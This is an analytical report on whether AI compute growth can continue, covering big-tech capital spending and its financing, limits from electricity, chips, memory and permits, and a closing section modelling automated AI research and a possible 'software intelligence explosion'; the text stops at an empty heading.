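Larger budgets account for about three quarters of the doublings in training compute. Total spending on AI hardware could keep growing at its 2026 rate until about 2030 before taking up an implausible share of the world economy. If it grew as fast as the cost of training runs, it would reach that share earlier. Financing may become a problem sooner, because the largest buyers already spend nearly all the cash their businesses generate.

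### What the largest buyers spend

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company Alphabet spent about $410 billion in 2025 on capital expenditure, meaning long-lived assets, chiefly data centres and chips. After first-quarter earnings in 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, 77% more than in 2025, according to a Financial Times count relayed by Tom's Hardware. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that their combined forecasts for the year rose from at least $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion by late October. In the third quarter alone they spent over $210 billion, or 84% of their total for 2024. That puts the 2024 total at about $250 billion, so growth sped up from about 64% in 2025 to a planned 77% in 2026.

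The companies have said only that spending will rise substantially in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely. Bank of America's estimate goes up to $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. That would be about 60% more than in 2026, or less if the bank counted more than these four companies. SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centres, plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, up from $88 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times.

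Capital expenditure is an imperfect measure of spending on AI. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that US spending on AI compute grew more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, much faster than the four companies' capital expenditure. AI's share of technology budgets has probably been growing, and it can't grow much more once AI takes up nearly all of them.

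### The arithmetic up to 2030

The table extends the planned spending of $725 billion to 2030 at four growth rates. The last rate, 3.5-fold a year, is how fast the cost of training leading models has risen. For comparison, world output is roughly $120 trillion a year. The final column multiplies each growth rate by 1.49, the factor by which chips' price-performance improves each year, and ignores inflation.

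| Growth of spending per year | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 | 2030 spending as a share of today's world output | Growth per year in compute bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.9 trillion | $1.0 trillion | $1.5 trillion | 1% | 1.8× |
| 60% | $1.2 trillion | $1.9 trillion | $4.8 trillion | 4% | 2.4× |
| 77% | $1.3 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $7.1 trillion | 6% | 2.6× |
| 3.5-fold | $2.5 trillion | $8.9 trillion | $109 trillion | 91% | 5.2× |

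Growth of 77% a year would be extraordinary but not obviously impossible. The world invests roughly a quarter of its output, so $7.1 trillion would be nearly a quarter of all investment today. The 2.6-fold growth in compute in that row is close to the 2.5-fold growth that Epoch AI finds in chip sales, which suggests that the spending figures are a reasonable guide.

The last row is impossible, but that doesn't mean training costs must stop growing 3.5-fold a year before 2030, because a training run uses only a small part of what these companies buy. If the largest run of 2026 cost $1 billion, which is near the top of the range for GPT-4.5, the largest in 2030 would cost $150 billion at that rate. That is 2% of the spending in the 77% row and 10% of the spending in the 20% row. But total spending can't grow as fast as training costs, so the largest runs would have to take a larger share of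 the compute each year, which can't continue indefinitely.

### Why investors might slow down first

Spending could also slow long before it reaches any limit set by the size of the economy. In 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that it would, because investors can't predict the return on a much larger investment. An economic model called GATE implies that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, a result Edelman and Ho consider dubious. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion in 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho expect investors to increase spending perhaps tenfold at a time, and to see what each increase earns before paying for the next.

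Each increase in spending also takes longer than the last. A developer can rent $30 million worth of chips almost at once, but buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. At $3 billion, the developer needs a new data centre, which takes one to two years. At $10–30 billion, it needs a very large data centre with its own power plant, which takes two to three years. An investment of $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take four to five years. Edelman and Ho estimate that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between the decision to invest and the first evidence of returns.

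They applied this to OpenAI, which had about $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025. At the 2.2-fold yearly growth they estimated, the company would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but they expected longer lead times to delay this until around 2035. The delay reaches five years only because waiting times accumulate from one step to the next. A single year's delay for each tenfold increase would move the date only to about 2032. They acknowledged that lead times might grow by only four months per tenfold increase, since xAI built the first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and governments or very determined investors could pay to speed up other projects. But they were confident spending would slow.

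Spending on compute has not slowed so far. The four largest buyers increased their spending faster in 2026 than in 2025, and raised their plans during the year. OpenAI's computing capacity, measured in electrical power, grew roughly threefold in 2025, from about 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts according to its finance chief, which is more than the assumed 2.2-fold. Companies are also committing money years before they can know the returns. According to Fitzgerald, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, equal to about four and a half years of capital expenditure at its 2026 level. Commitments like these are hard to reconcile with the idea that investors wait for results at every step.

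Other evidence fits the argument better. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late. Investors are also becoming less patient. According to Finance.ua, the largest technology companies lost nearly $900 billion in market value after their third-quarter results. Alphabet's shares fell 13%, partly because of slower growth in its search business. One year is too short to refute a forecast that runs to 2035, but the slowdown Edelman and Ho expected "soon" is at least late. In its own overview of trends, updated in November 2026, Epoch AI still describes growth in compute and investment as likely to continue through 2030.

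### Running out of GDP

If companies do keep expanding, the size of the economy eventually limits how much they can spend. The economist Basil Halperin calls this argument "running out of GDP". Cunningham and colleagues, who include Halperin, summarise it by saying that productivity may not grow fast enough to support continued investment in AI research. They listed Halperin's paper on the argument as forthcoming in September 2026, and there seems to be no published version yet.

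The reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Steady progress needs exponential growth in compute. If spending supplies most of that growth, it rises much faster than output and takes a larger share of output every year. When the share reaches the most that society will pay, spending can grow only as fast as output. The time this takes is

years = log(highest share / current share) / log(growth factor of spending / growth factor of output).

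The planned spending of $725 billion is about 0.6% of world output. If spending grows 77% a year and output grows 5%, both before adjusting for inflation, spending will reach 5% of output in about 4 years and 20% in 6.7 years. Nobody knows the highest share society would accept, but raising the limit from 5% to 20% would add less than three years. If spending grew 3.5-fold a year instead, it would reach 20% of output in under three years.

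After that, compute could grow only about 1.6-fold a year, with spending rising 5% and price-performance improving 49%. In doublings per year, that is a little over a quarter of the current pace of training compute. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, similarly concludes that growth in training compute will fall to between a third and a quarter of its earlier pace after 2027–2029. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also consider it unclear whether compute can keep growing at its current rate until 2030.

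AI might raise the limit by making the economy grow faster. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that growth could reach 10–15% a year, and others in the industry expect much more. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, even though they expect AI's capabilities to advance very quickly. They think 4–5% is more reasonable. Halperin's *Macrohistory in Six Facts* (2026) gives reasons for both views. US output per person has grown about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, cars and computers spread, but over human history as a whole, growth in total output has sped up.

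Faster economic growth would postpone the limit only slightly. If output grew 15% a year instead of 5%, spending that rose 77% a year would reach 20% of output after 8.1 years instead of 6.7. Faster growth would make a larger difference after that, since compute could then grow 1.7-fold a year, funded by a quickly expanding economy.

### Can revenue pay for the expansion?

Companies don't need the whole economy to grow if customers move existing spending to AI, and AI revenue is rising quickly. OpenAI's annualised revenue (current revenue scaled up to a full year) was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief, as reported by Sherwood News. The 2026 figures are less certain. Axios reported in September, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI was close to $70 billion. Reuters reported in August, from a single unnamed source, that Anthropic had passed $65 billion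 by the end of July. If both reports are right, each company's revenue is equivalent to about 0.2% of US output. An earlier post by an investor, *Random thoughts while gazing at the misty AI Frontier*, put each at a rumoured $30 billion or so, which is about 0.1%.

Together these figures come to about $135 billion, less than a fifth of the four largest buyers' capital expenditure. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, with Anthropic's growing much faster. If the two laboratories' revenue keeps tripling each year while the buyers' capital expenditure grows 77% a year, the two would be equal in a little over three years, at about $4.5 trillion. If revenue only doubles each year, both would exceed world output before revenue caught up.

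Revenue doesn't have to match capital expenditure in the same year, because the equipment lasts for several years. The four companies also use their data centres for search, advertising and other cloud customers. Even so, the optimistic case depends on revenue growing until it would soon be very large compared with the economy. Revenue of $4.5 trillion would be 15% of today's US output, which The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* puts at $30 trillion. Customers would pay that much only if AI did a large part of the work that businesses now pay people to do.

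Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. But current revenue from AI may understate its value. In another study they cite, people valued chatbots at considerably more than the companies earned from them.

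Cloud revenue supports continued growth in spending less than it seems to. Revenue at Amazon's cloud division grew 39% in the third quarter, to $46 billion, but its capital expenditure doubled to $51 billion. AI laboratories are also large cloud customers, and Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investors fund most of the laboratories' spending. Some of the cloud companies' growth therefore comes from investors' expectations about AI rather than from people who use it.

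Amazon expects the division to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and its chief executive told investors that the company could fund its plans. Meta expects to make its Muse models more than ten times cheaper to run within a year, and says this would make them profitable once their revenue is large enough. These are the companies' own forecasts, but Meta's cost forecast is plausible given how quickly the cost of a given level of capability has fallen. The savings would help less if competition forced Meta to lower its prices too.

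### Borrowed money and ageing chips

Until recently, the largest buyers could pay for their data centres out of the cash their businesses generated. In the first nine months of 2025, they generated $402 billion in cash and their capital expenditure was $257 billion. In the same period a year later, they generated $498 billion and their capital expenditure was $497 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a report on the Turkish site Hisse.net. Alphabet and Meta also stopped buying back their own shares, on which they had spent over $66 billion in the first nine months of 2025.

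In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $45 billion more than their businesses brought in. The largest technology companies still reported record profits. This is possible because companies pay for a server upfront, but accountants spread its cost over the years it is in use. Much of the cost of the 2026 expansion will therefore reduce profits in later years.

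Companies now have to raise more of the money from outside. LaC News24 reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and that Goldman Sachs expects the companies' debt to grow by another $400 billion in 2027. Bank of America estimates capital expenditure of $1,163 billion and a cash shortfall of about $163 billion, which implies that the companies generate about $1 trillion from their operations. The four largest buyers are on course to generate roughly $660 billion from operations in 2026, only 24% more than a year earlier. The shortfall will be larger than the bank estimates unless this cash grows much faster or the estimate covers more companies.

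Some arrangements also make the companies' obligations harder to see. Meta owns 20% of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will rent the buildings when they are ready. It also plans to sell $95 billion of securities with support from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, whose chips it buys. If AI revenue disappoints, suppliers that help finance their customers could lose both sales and the money they have put at risk.

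Lenders also have to consider what the equipment would be worth if a borrower failed. About 65% of Alphabet's recent infrastructure spending went on servers and networking equipment, which the company expects to use for six years. If new chips offer 49% more performance per dollar every year, an old chip is worth about 67% of its original price after one year, 30% after three and 9% after six. But a server written down evenly over six years is still on the company's books at half its original price after three.

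So far, prices have held up much better than this. According to Epoch AI, the inflation-adjusted price of a new H100 fell only about 20% between early 2023 and the end of 2025, because demand exceeded supply. But if a company can't repay its debts, it will probably be at a time when demand for AI is weak, which is when old chips will be hardest to sell.

### Earlier forecasts of a cost limit

People have warned before that AI would soon become too expensive. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser gave one of the best-known warnings in *AI and Compute* (2022), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. OpenAI had found in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. Lohn and Musser concluded that this trend could last a few more years at most and might already have ended.

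They were right about that trend. If it had continued for four years from the start of 2022, the largest runs would have used about 18,000 times as much compute. Even with chip price-performance improving 49% a year, the cost of a run would have risen from $10 million to $36 billion. Training compute has instead doubled about every 5.2 months since 2020. At that slower pace, the cost rises from $10 million to $1.3 billion in four years, which several companies can afford. The limit applied to the earlier growth rate, and somewhat slower growth could continue for years.

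A later CSET study, published in 2023, calculated that raising a model's computing budget from $10 million to $100 million had increased the share of programming problems it solved from about 65% to 75%. A model with a $1 billion budget would solve about 80%, and one with a $1 trillion budget only 90%. The study suggested that diminishing returns were already reducing demand for larger models, and that growth in training compute seemed to be slowing.

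This forecast was less accurate. The fivefold trend continued at least into 2025, and capital expenditure by the four largest buyers has nearly tripled since 2024. The study noted that records on programming problems already exceeded its projections because users had found better ways to apply existing models. That observation has held up well, since better methods account for much of the progress after GPT-4.

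These forecasts don't show that the cost limit will always keep rising. OpenAI was confident in 2018 because training budgets were small compared with the trillion dollars a year that the world spent on hardware. Four companies' combined capital expenditure may reach that amount in 2027. Individual training runs still cost far less, but the companies' total budgets have much less room to grow than they did when CSET issued its first warning.

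## Which physical resources limit the supply of compute?

Developers can buy compute only as fast as suppliers can deliver electricity, chips, memory and buildings. In late 2026, power connections, memory and electrical equipment are scarce, and many data centres will open late. The shortages have so far delayed the expansion but not stopped it, since sales of AI chips are still growing about 2.5-fold a year. But electricity supply and the largest sites are growing more slowly than training runs, and developers can make up the difference for only a few years.

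### What Epoch AI expected in 2024

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated the largest training run that would be physically possible by the end of the decade. It considered four constraints separately.

| Constraint | Why it limits training | Largest run possible by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Sites need power stations and grid connections | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
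| Chips | Factories take time to expand | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | Developers may run out of text, images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Chips must finish one batch of data before they start the next | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Together, these limits allowed a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit and chip production the second.

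The forecast matched the growth in training compute that Epoch AI saw at the time, which was fourfold a year. Epoch AI now reports fivefold growth. At that rate, starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, training runs would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the spring of 2029, so developers would need the power and chips more than a year earlier than the forecast assumed.

Data was the most uncertain constraint. The largest known training sets had about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and the indexed web had perhaps 500 trillion. Using all of it would allow 30 times as much data and a network 30 times as large, and so 900 times as much compute. The forecast left out artificial data, which developers now use widely, so a shortage of text looks less serious than it did. But producing good artificial data takes compute, and Epoch AI roughly estimated that it could take as much as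 the training run itself.

### How much electricity AI needs

AI's power demand depends on how fast compute grows and how fast chips become more efficient:

growth of power = growth of compute / growth of energy efficiency,

where each term is a yearly growth factor. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement in energy efficiency at about 40% a year. If compute grows 2.5-fold, power therefore grows 2.5/1.4, or about 1.8-fold.

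Developers can also reduce the power a single training run needs by using 8-bit arithmetic and training for longer. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed 16,000 H100s and about 27 megawatts (MW). A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI assumed that chips would be four times as efficient by 2030, that 8-bit arithmetic would double their efficiency again, and that the run would last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama did, or 6 gigawatts (GW).

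AI data centres worldwide had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. If that grew 1.8-fold a year, it would reach about 550 GW by the end of 2030. By comparison, all of US industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025 (Ostrovsky 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). If efficiency improved by only 13% a year, as it did between Nvidia's H100 and B300, AI would need about 1,600 GW. It is hard to see how anyone could supply even 550 GW by 2030, so either compute growth will slow or efficiency will have to improve much faster.

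The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, expects far less growth. Data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2024, according to Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the total at 485 TWh in 2025 and projects 950 TWh in 2030. The agency had previously projected about 945 TWh, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*.

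The IEA expects electricity use at AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, which is growth of about 25% a year. With efficiency improving by 40% a year, the computing capacity in use would grow only about 1.7-fold a year, which implies a marked slowdown from the current 2.5-fold annual growth in chip sales. The IEA says bottlenecks in energy and chip supply make faster growth less likely in the near term, but it sees room for higher demand after 2030.

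Forecasts of this kind have been too low before. In 2024, Epoch AI expected AI data centres in the United States to reach about 30 GW by 2030, up from roughly 3 GW at the end of 2023. Epoch AI now tracks 99 AI data centres, most of them in the United States, which already have 15.7 GW for computing equipment alone. Current consumption is also uncertain. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* gives the IEA's estimate of 485 TWh and another of 788 TWh, which includes cryptocurrency mining.

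The global total is also a poor guide to whether a particular site can get power. According to the IEA, data centres would use only about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, but the largest one under construction could use as much electricity as 2 million households do. That power has to reach a single site through local lines and substations, so spare power stations even a few hundred kilometres away are no help if the lines between are full.

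### Grid connections and ways around them

The power supplied to US data centres has grown by an average of 19% a year since 2000, while grid capacity has grown by 2% a year, according to figures from the insurance broker Howden cited in *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026). The gap mattered little while data centres were small, but by 2025 they used about 5% of the grid's capacity. Howden estimates that to stay at 5% until 2030, they would have to get up to 58% of their power, or about 110 GW, from outside the grid. The firm considers this unlikely.

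Expanding the grid takes longer than building a data centre. US power plants and storage projects completed between 2018 and 2024 typically started operating more than four years after requesting a grid connection. New transmission lines in Northern Virginia, the largest US data-centre market, take eight years or more, according to TechTarget's *Power-constrained data architecture curbing AI ambitions*. Electrical transformers, which change the voltage between the lines and the site, could take up to two years to arrive in 2024. Epoch AI finds that developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in 2.1 years. That figure may be slightly optimistic, because Epoch AI dates each construction stage to the earliest point a site should have reached it.

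At the end of 2024, large new customers in Texas had asked for 63 GW of grid power. By June 2026 they had asked for 474 GW, more than five times the state's record peak demand, and about 90% of this was for data centres. *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* (McEntush, 2026), an essay from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes how Texas then froze new permits. But the queue greatly overstates real demand. The data centres in it would need about 14 times the power capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025. Developers often apply for several sites at once, and some have no customers. Planners can't tell which projects are serious, and they don't want households to pay for lines to data centres that nobody builds.

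Developers can avoid the queue by generating their own power, usually from natural gas. Cost is not the main obstacle. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* estimates that Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana will cost $61.8 billion and supply 1,632 MW to its computing equipment, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. In 2024, Epoch AI put the construction cost of a gas plant without carbon capture at about $0.9 billion per gigawatt. Even if gas plants now cost several times as much, they would still cost far less than the data centre. Meta is funding ten gas-fired plants for Hyperion, according to The Next Web.

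Turbines are the harder problem, because manufacturers can't keep up with orders for gas turbines, which rose 70% in 2025. The IEA calculates that a data centre relying on its own gas power also needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, to cover breakdowns and sudden changes in load. The agency expects on-site gas to power 15 to 27 GW of data centres by 2030. At 1.8-fold annual growth, AI data centres would need about 24 GW of new capacity in 2026, so the on-site gas expected by 2030 might cover roughly one year's growth.

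Data centres could draw more power from the existing grid if they cut their use when demand peaks. Grids must have enough capacity for those few hours, so lines and power stations have some to spare most of the rest of the time. If US data centres cut their annual electricity use by 0.25%, all of it at peak times, the grid could supply another 76 GW, according to Ostrovsky. That cut is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. In May, Texas approved a 760 MW campus beside a gas plant on the condition that it could cut its use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes. Ostrovsky notes that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy, but it is the one option that needs neither new lines nor many new turbines.

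### Chips and memory

In 2024, the main limits on chip production were packaging and memory. Packaging joins a processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply it with data. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, planned to raise its packaging capacity from about 15,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 34,000 a month at the end of 2024, and by 60% a year through 2026. New packaging plants need specially trained staff and complex equipment from many suppliers.

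Epoch AI expected the number of AI chips produced to grow by 30% to 100% a year and new chips to be 44% faster each year. Together, these would increase the computing capacity produced 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. Sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year, so chip production has kept up with the forecast.

Memory is now a more serious problem. The IEA reports that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory developed within about six months, and it expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Manufacturers increased output quickly in 2024 partly by switching production from ordinary memory, but they can do this only while enough ordinary production remains. At the time, one analyst firm expected the volume of high-bandwidth memory to grow 45% a year until 2028. If chips keep needing the same amount of memory per unit of computing speed, compute can grow only as fast as memory output. Sales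 of computing capacity have grown much faster than 45% a year, so manufacturers have probably produced more memory than the firm expected, or designers have used less of it per unit of speed.

The supply of silicon wafers is a more distant limit. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's H100s would use only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for the type of wafer they require. If computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and chips become 44% faster each year, the number of chips must grow 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI expected advanced wafer production to grow only 5% to 20% a year. At those rates, these chips would go from 5% of production to all of it in six to eight years, or between 2030 and 2032. After that, computing capacity could grow only 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year unless manufacturers built factories faster. This crude calculation leaves out other AI chips, which would make the date earlier.

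### Can one site hold the largest training run?

Epoch AI expects Hyperion to have the computing capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, compared with 1.5 million at Colossus 2, the largest site today. The capacity of the largest site would then have grown 2.5-fold in 14 months, or about 2.2-fold a year. (Epoch AI's page on Hyperion gives 4.1 million, or growth of about 2.4-fold a year.) To grow fivefold a year, the largest site would need the capacity of nearly 10 million H100s by January 2028.

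This is also slower than the 3.3-fold yearly growth since August 2024, although Epoch AI based that rate on only ten observations, and its simulations of possible errors gave rates from 2.3- to 5.1-fold. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

Growth in power is slowing too. The power capacity of the largest data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the current largest, built by Amazon for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, which would be a doubling time of about 16 months. The 2024 forecast allowed for sites of 1 to 5 GW by 2030, so these plans are still within its range.

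Slower growth in site capacity doesn't immediately prevent fivefold growth in training compute, because a developer can train for longer. In January 2028, a run on the fivefold trend would use about 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Hyperion would need about 290 days for this at 30% of its peak 16-bit speed, or about 145 days with 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* similarly estimated that the largest run of late 2027 could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, fewer than Hyperion should have.

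These gains soon run out. By January 2029, the trend would require 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, twice what Hyperion could do in a year even with 8-bit arithmetic. Developers are also unlikely to train one model for more than a year, because they would miss better methods discovered in the meantime.

The next option is to train one model at several sites. Each site processes part of every batch of data, and the sites combine their results before they start the next batch. In Epoch AI's example, a fibre-optic loop of 11,000 km connects data centres across the United States, and signals take about 0.11 seconds to make the two round trips needed after each batch. That delay still allows 240 million batches in 300 days, enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

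The amount of data the sites exchange is a tighter limit. For a neural network with 16 trillion parameters, a single high-end switch would need about five seconds to transfer the data for each batch, which limits the training run to about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Using many switches in parallel, along with the improvements Epoch AI expected by 2030, would raise the limit to at least 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The extra cables and switches would be cheap compared with the chips.

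In a later report, Epoch AI describes a 10 GW training run spread over a dozen sites, but expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts first. As of June 2026, few clusters spanned several campuses, and developers had demonstrated them only below the largest scale. If such clusters work at full scale, a developer could use all its sites for one run. Its total supply of chips and power would then limit the run, and that supply also grows much less than fivefold a year.

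### Permits, water and local opposition

New sites also need permission, which has become harder to get. By May 2026, US politicians had proposed at least 18 state bills and 86 local moratoriums, according to ITPro's *AI data center growth stymied by power constraints*. On 3 November, voters rejected data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In a survey last summer, 61% of US adults opposed new data centres in their area.

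Electricity prices are one reason. Arshad cites a Cornell University study which found that data centres raised wholesale prices by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area in 2025. In the four grids it covered, data centres paid only 38% of the infrastructure costs their growth caused. The problem is partly who pays, and governments could settle that by charging data centres more. Power is a small part of the cost of AI, so most developers could probably afford the higher charges.

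A lack of water may rule out some dry locations for data centers, but there is no good evidence that it limits the total supply of compute. Liquid coolant carries heat from the chips to water, which releases it outdoors. In a survey by Bloom Energy, which sells on-site power systems, developers named water consumption among the community concerns most likely to influence their projects. There is little public information on how much water data centers use. When Texas asked 377 companies about their use of resources, only 28 had answered by June.

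*Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports that after the November elections, the analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned data-centre capacity faced new risks, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. That is more than six times the capacity of all AI data centres at the end of 2025. Developers could not have built most of it within a few years anyway, so many plans could fail without reducing what they build. Opposition reduces construction more when it stops sites that already have power and customers, because these are the hardest to replace.

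### Delays and ceilings

Developers planned to open 110 data centres in 2025, but 26% were delayed and another 10% quietly changed their target dates, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026). The research firm behind those figures expected delays at 30% to 50% of projects in 2026. An energy specialist at the insurance firm Marsh now expects 50% to 60% of projects to miss the one-to-two-year schedules that developers count on. These two forecasts may define a delay differently, but they suggest the problem is getting worse. Martucci (2026) reports in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that shortages of skilled workers and equipment threaten even projects backed by the largest technology companies.

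Delays reduce compute growth less than these percentages suggest. Suppose developers plan to add 2.5 times as much capacity each year but, starting this year, half of each year's planned capacity arrives a year late. In the first year, they add only half of what they planned. From the second year on, late arrivals from the year before make up part of the shortfall, so additions stay 30% below plan and again grow 2.5-fold a year. The expansion then runs about five months behind schedule. The growth rate falls permanently only if delays keep affecting a larger share of capacity or keep getting longer.

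If power set a ceiling on compute, so that data centres could get no more of it at any reasonable price, unused chips would pile up and buyers would order fewer. Chip sales don't show this so far. But outsiders can't count the chips waiting for power, because Epoch AI's survey of data centres covers only 44% of the world's AI compute (*AI data centers*). In 2026, Microsoft's suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late, but chips waiting a few months for a building are a sign of delay rather than a ceiling.

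None of the four constraints looks likely to stop compute growth before 2030. Latency is the most distant, as its lower limit of 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP is 6,000 times the size of the biggest known training run. Power and chip production are much closer limits, but both are more likely to slow growth than to stop it. The IEA's projection implies that AI computing capacity will grow about 1.7-fold a year, and a shortage of advanced wafers could eventually have a similar effect. Sites now under construction should keep capacity growing faster than that until early 2028. After that, growth depends largely on power connections, turbines and factories that companies have to order now.

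## Can AI systems that do research outrun diminishing returns?

If money, power or chip production holds back the growth of compute, AI progress will depend more on algorithmic efficiency. But efficiency growth also fades when research input stops growing, at least while people do the research. AI systems that do research could change this, because more efficient systems can do more research on the same chips. A company's research workforce could then keep growing even if the company bought no more chips.

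### The threshold at r = 1

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research input R grows in proportion to efficiency A. Replacing R with A in the Jones equation gives

growth rate of A = A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β).

As efficiency improves, its growth rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. Since r is λ/β, the dividing line is r = 1, where efficiency grows exponentially at a constant rate.

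Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce but makes the next doubling harder. The research needed rises by a factor of 2^(1/r), which is 2.7 if r is 0.7 and 1.6 if r is 1.5. If the factor is below 2, the larger workforce finishes the next doubling faster than the last. The table shows three successive doublings, assuming that the first takes 30 days and that researchers don't duplicate each other's work (λ = 1).

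| Doubling | AI workforce | Research needed, r = 0.7 | Time, r = 0.7 | Research needed, r = 1.5 | Time, r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 30 days | 1 | 30 days |
| Second | 2 | 2.7 | 40 days | 1.6 | 24 days |
| Third | 4 | 7.2 | 54 days | 2.5 | 19 days |

If r stayed at 1.5, the doubling times would shrink so quickly that they would add up to no more than about 145 days, and the equation would predict infinite efficiency within five months. Since that is impossible, r must fall at some point. If r is 0.7, progress slows, with each doubling taking 35% longer than the one before, but the first five doublings still take only about ten months and make AI 32 times as efficient.

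Duplicated effort makes both cases less extreme, but the threshold for r stays at 1. If λ is 0.5, each doubling takes 16% longer than the last when r is 0.7, and 11% less time when r is 1.5.

It is higher if people still do part of the research. Acceleration then requires

r × e > 1,

where e is the number of doublings of research input that follow from one doubling of efficiency. Full automation makes e equal to 1. If e is only 0.5, r must exceed 2.

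### The argument for acceleration

Eth and Davidson argued in their Forethought report that AI could pass this threshold. They call a self-sustaining acceleration on fixed hardware a "software intelligence explosion."

Eth and Davidson's argument begins with the size of the AI workforce. Training a leading model takes far more compute than running one copy, so a company can use its training chips to run many copies afterwards. In early 2025, they estimated that a company could probably run hundreds of thousands, and they expected many millions within a few years. If each copy could match a top human researcher, they thought efficiency might double every month or two instead of about every six months.

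Each copy of the first AI systems able to do all the research may be much less productive than a human expert. If a copy needs thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thinking, even 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect later efficiency gains to reduce the computation needed, so they regard this low productivity as a delay.

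Whether progress then keeps speeding up depends on r. They estimated that r is between about 0.5 and 2 in a world with fixed hardware, and the threshold of 1 is the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale. They concluded that an acceleration was "at least decently likely" but that nobody could be confident either way. They thought it more likely if full automation comes early, because researchers will have used up fewer of the easy improvements by then.

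Training time could also slow progress, since the largest runs take months and each new generation of AI researchers has to wait for one to finish. Eth and Davidson reply that developers can use part of every efficiency gain to shorten the next run. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut a two-month run to three weeks and leave a tenfold gain for making the model better. This works only if large efficiency gains keep coming. If r is below 1, they arrive more and more slowly, which leaves less to split between shortening runs and improving models.

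### A simulation of the first year

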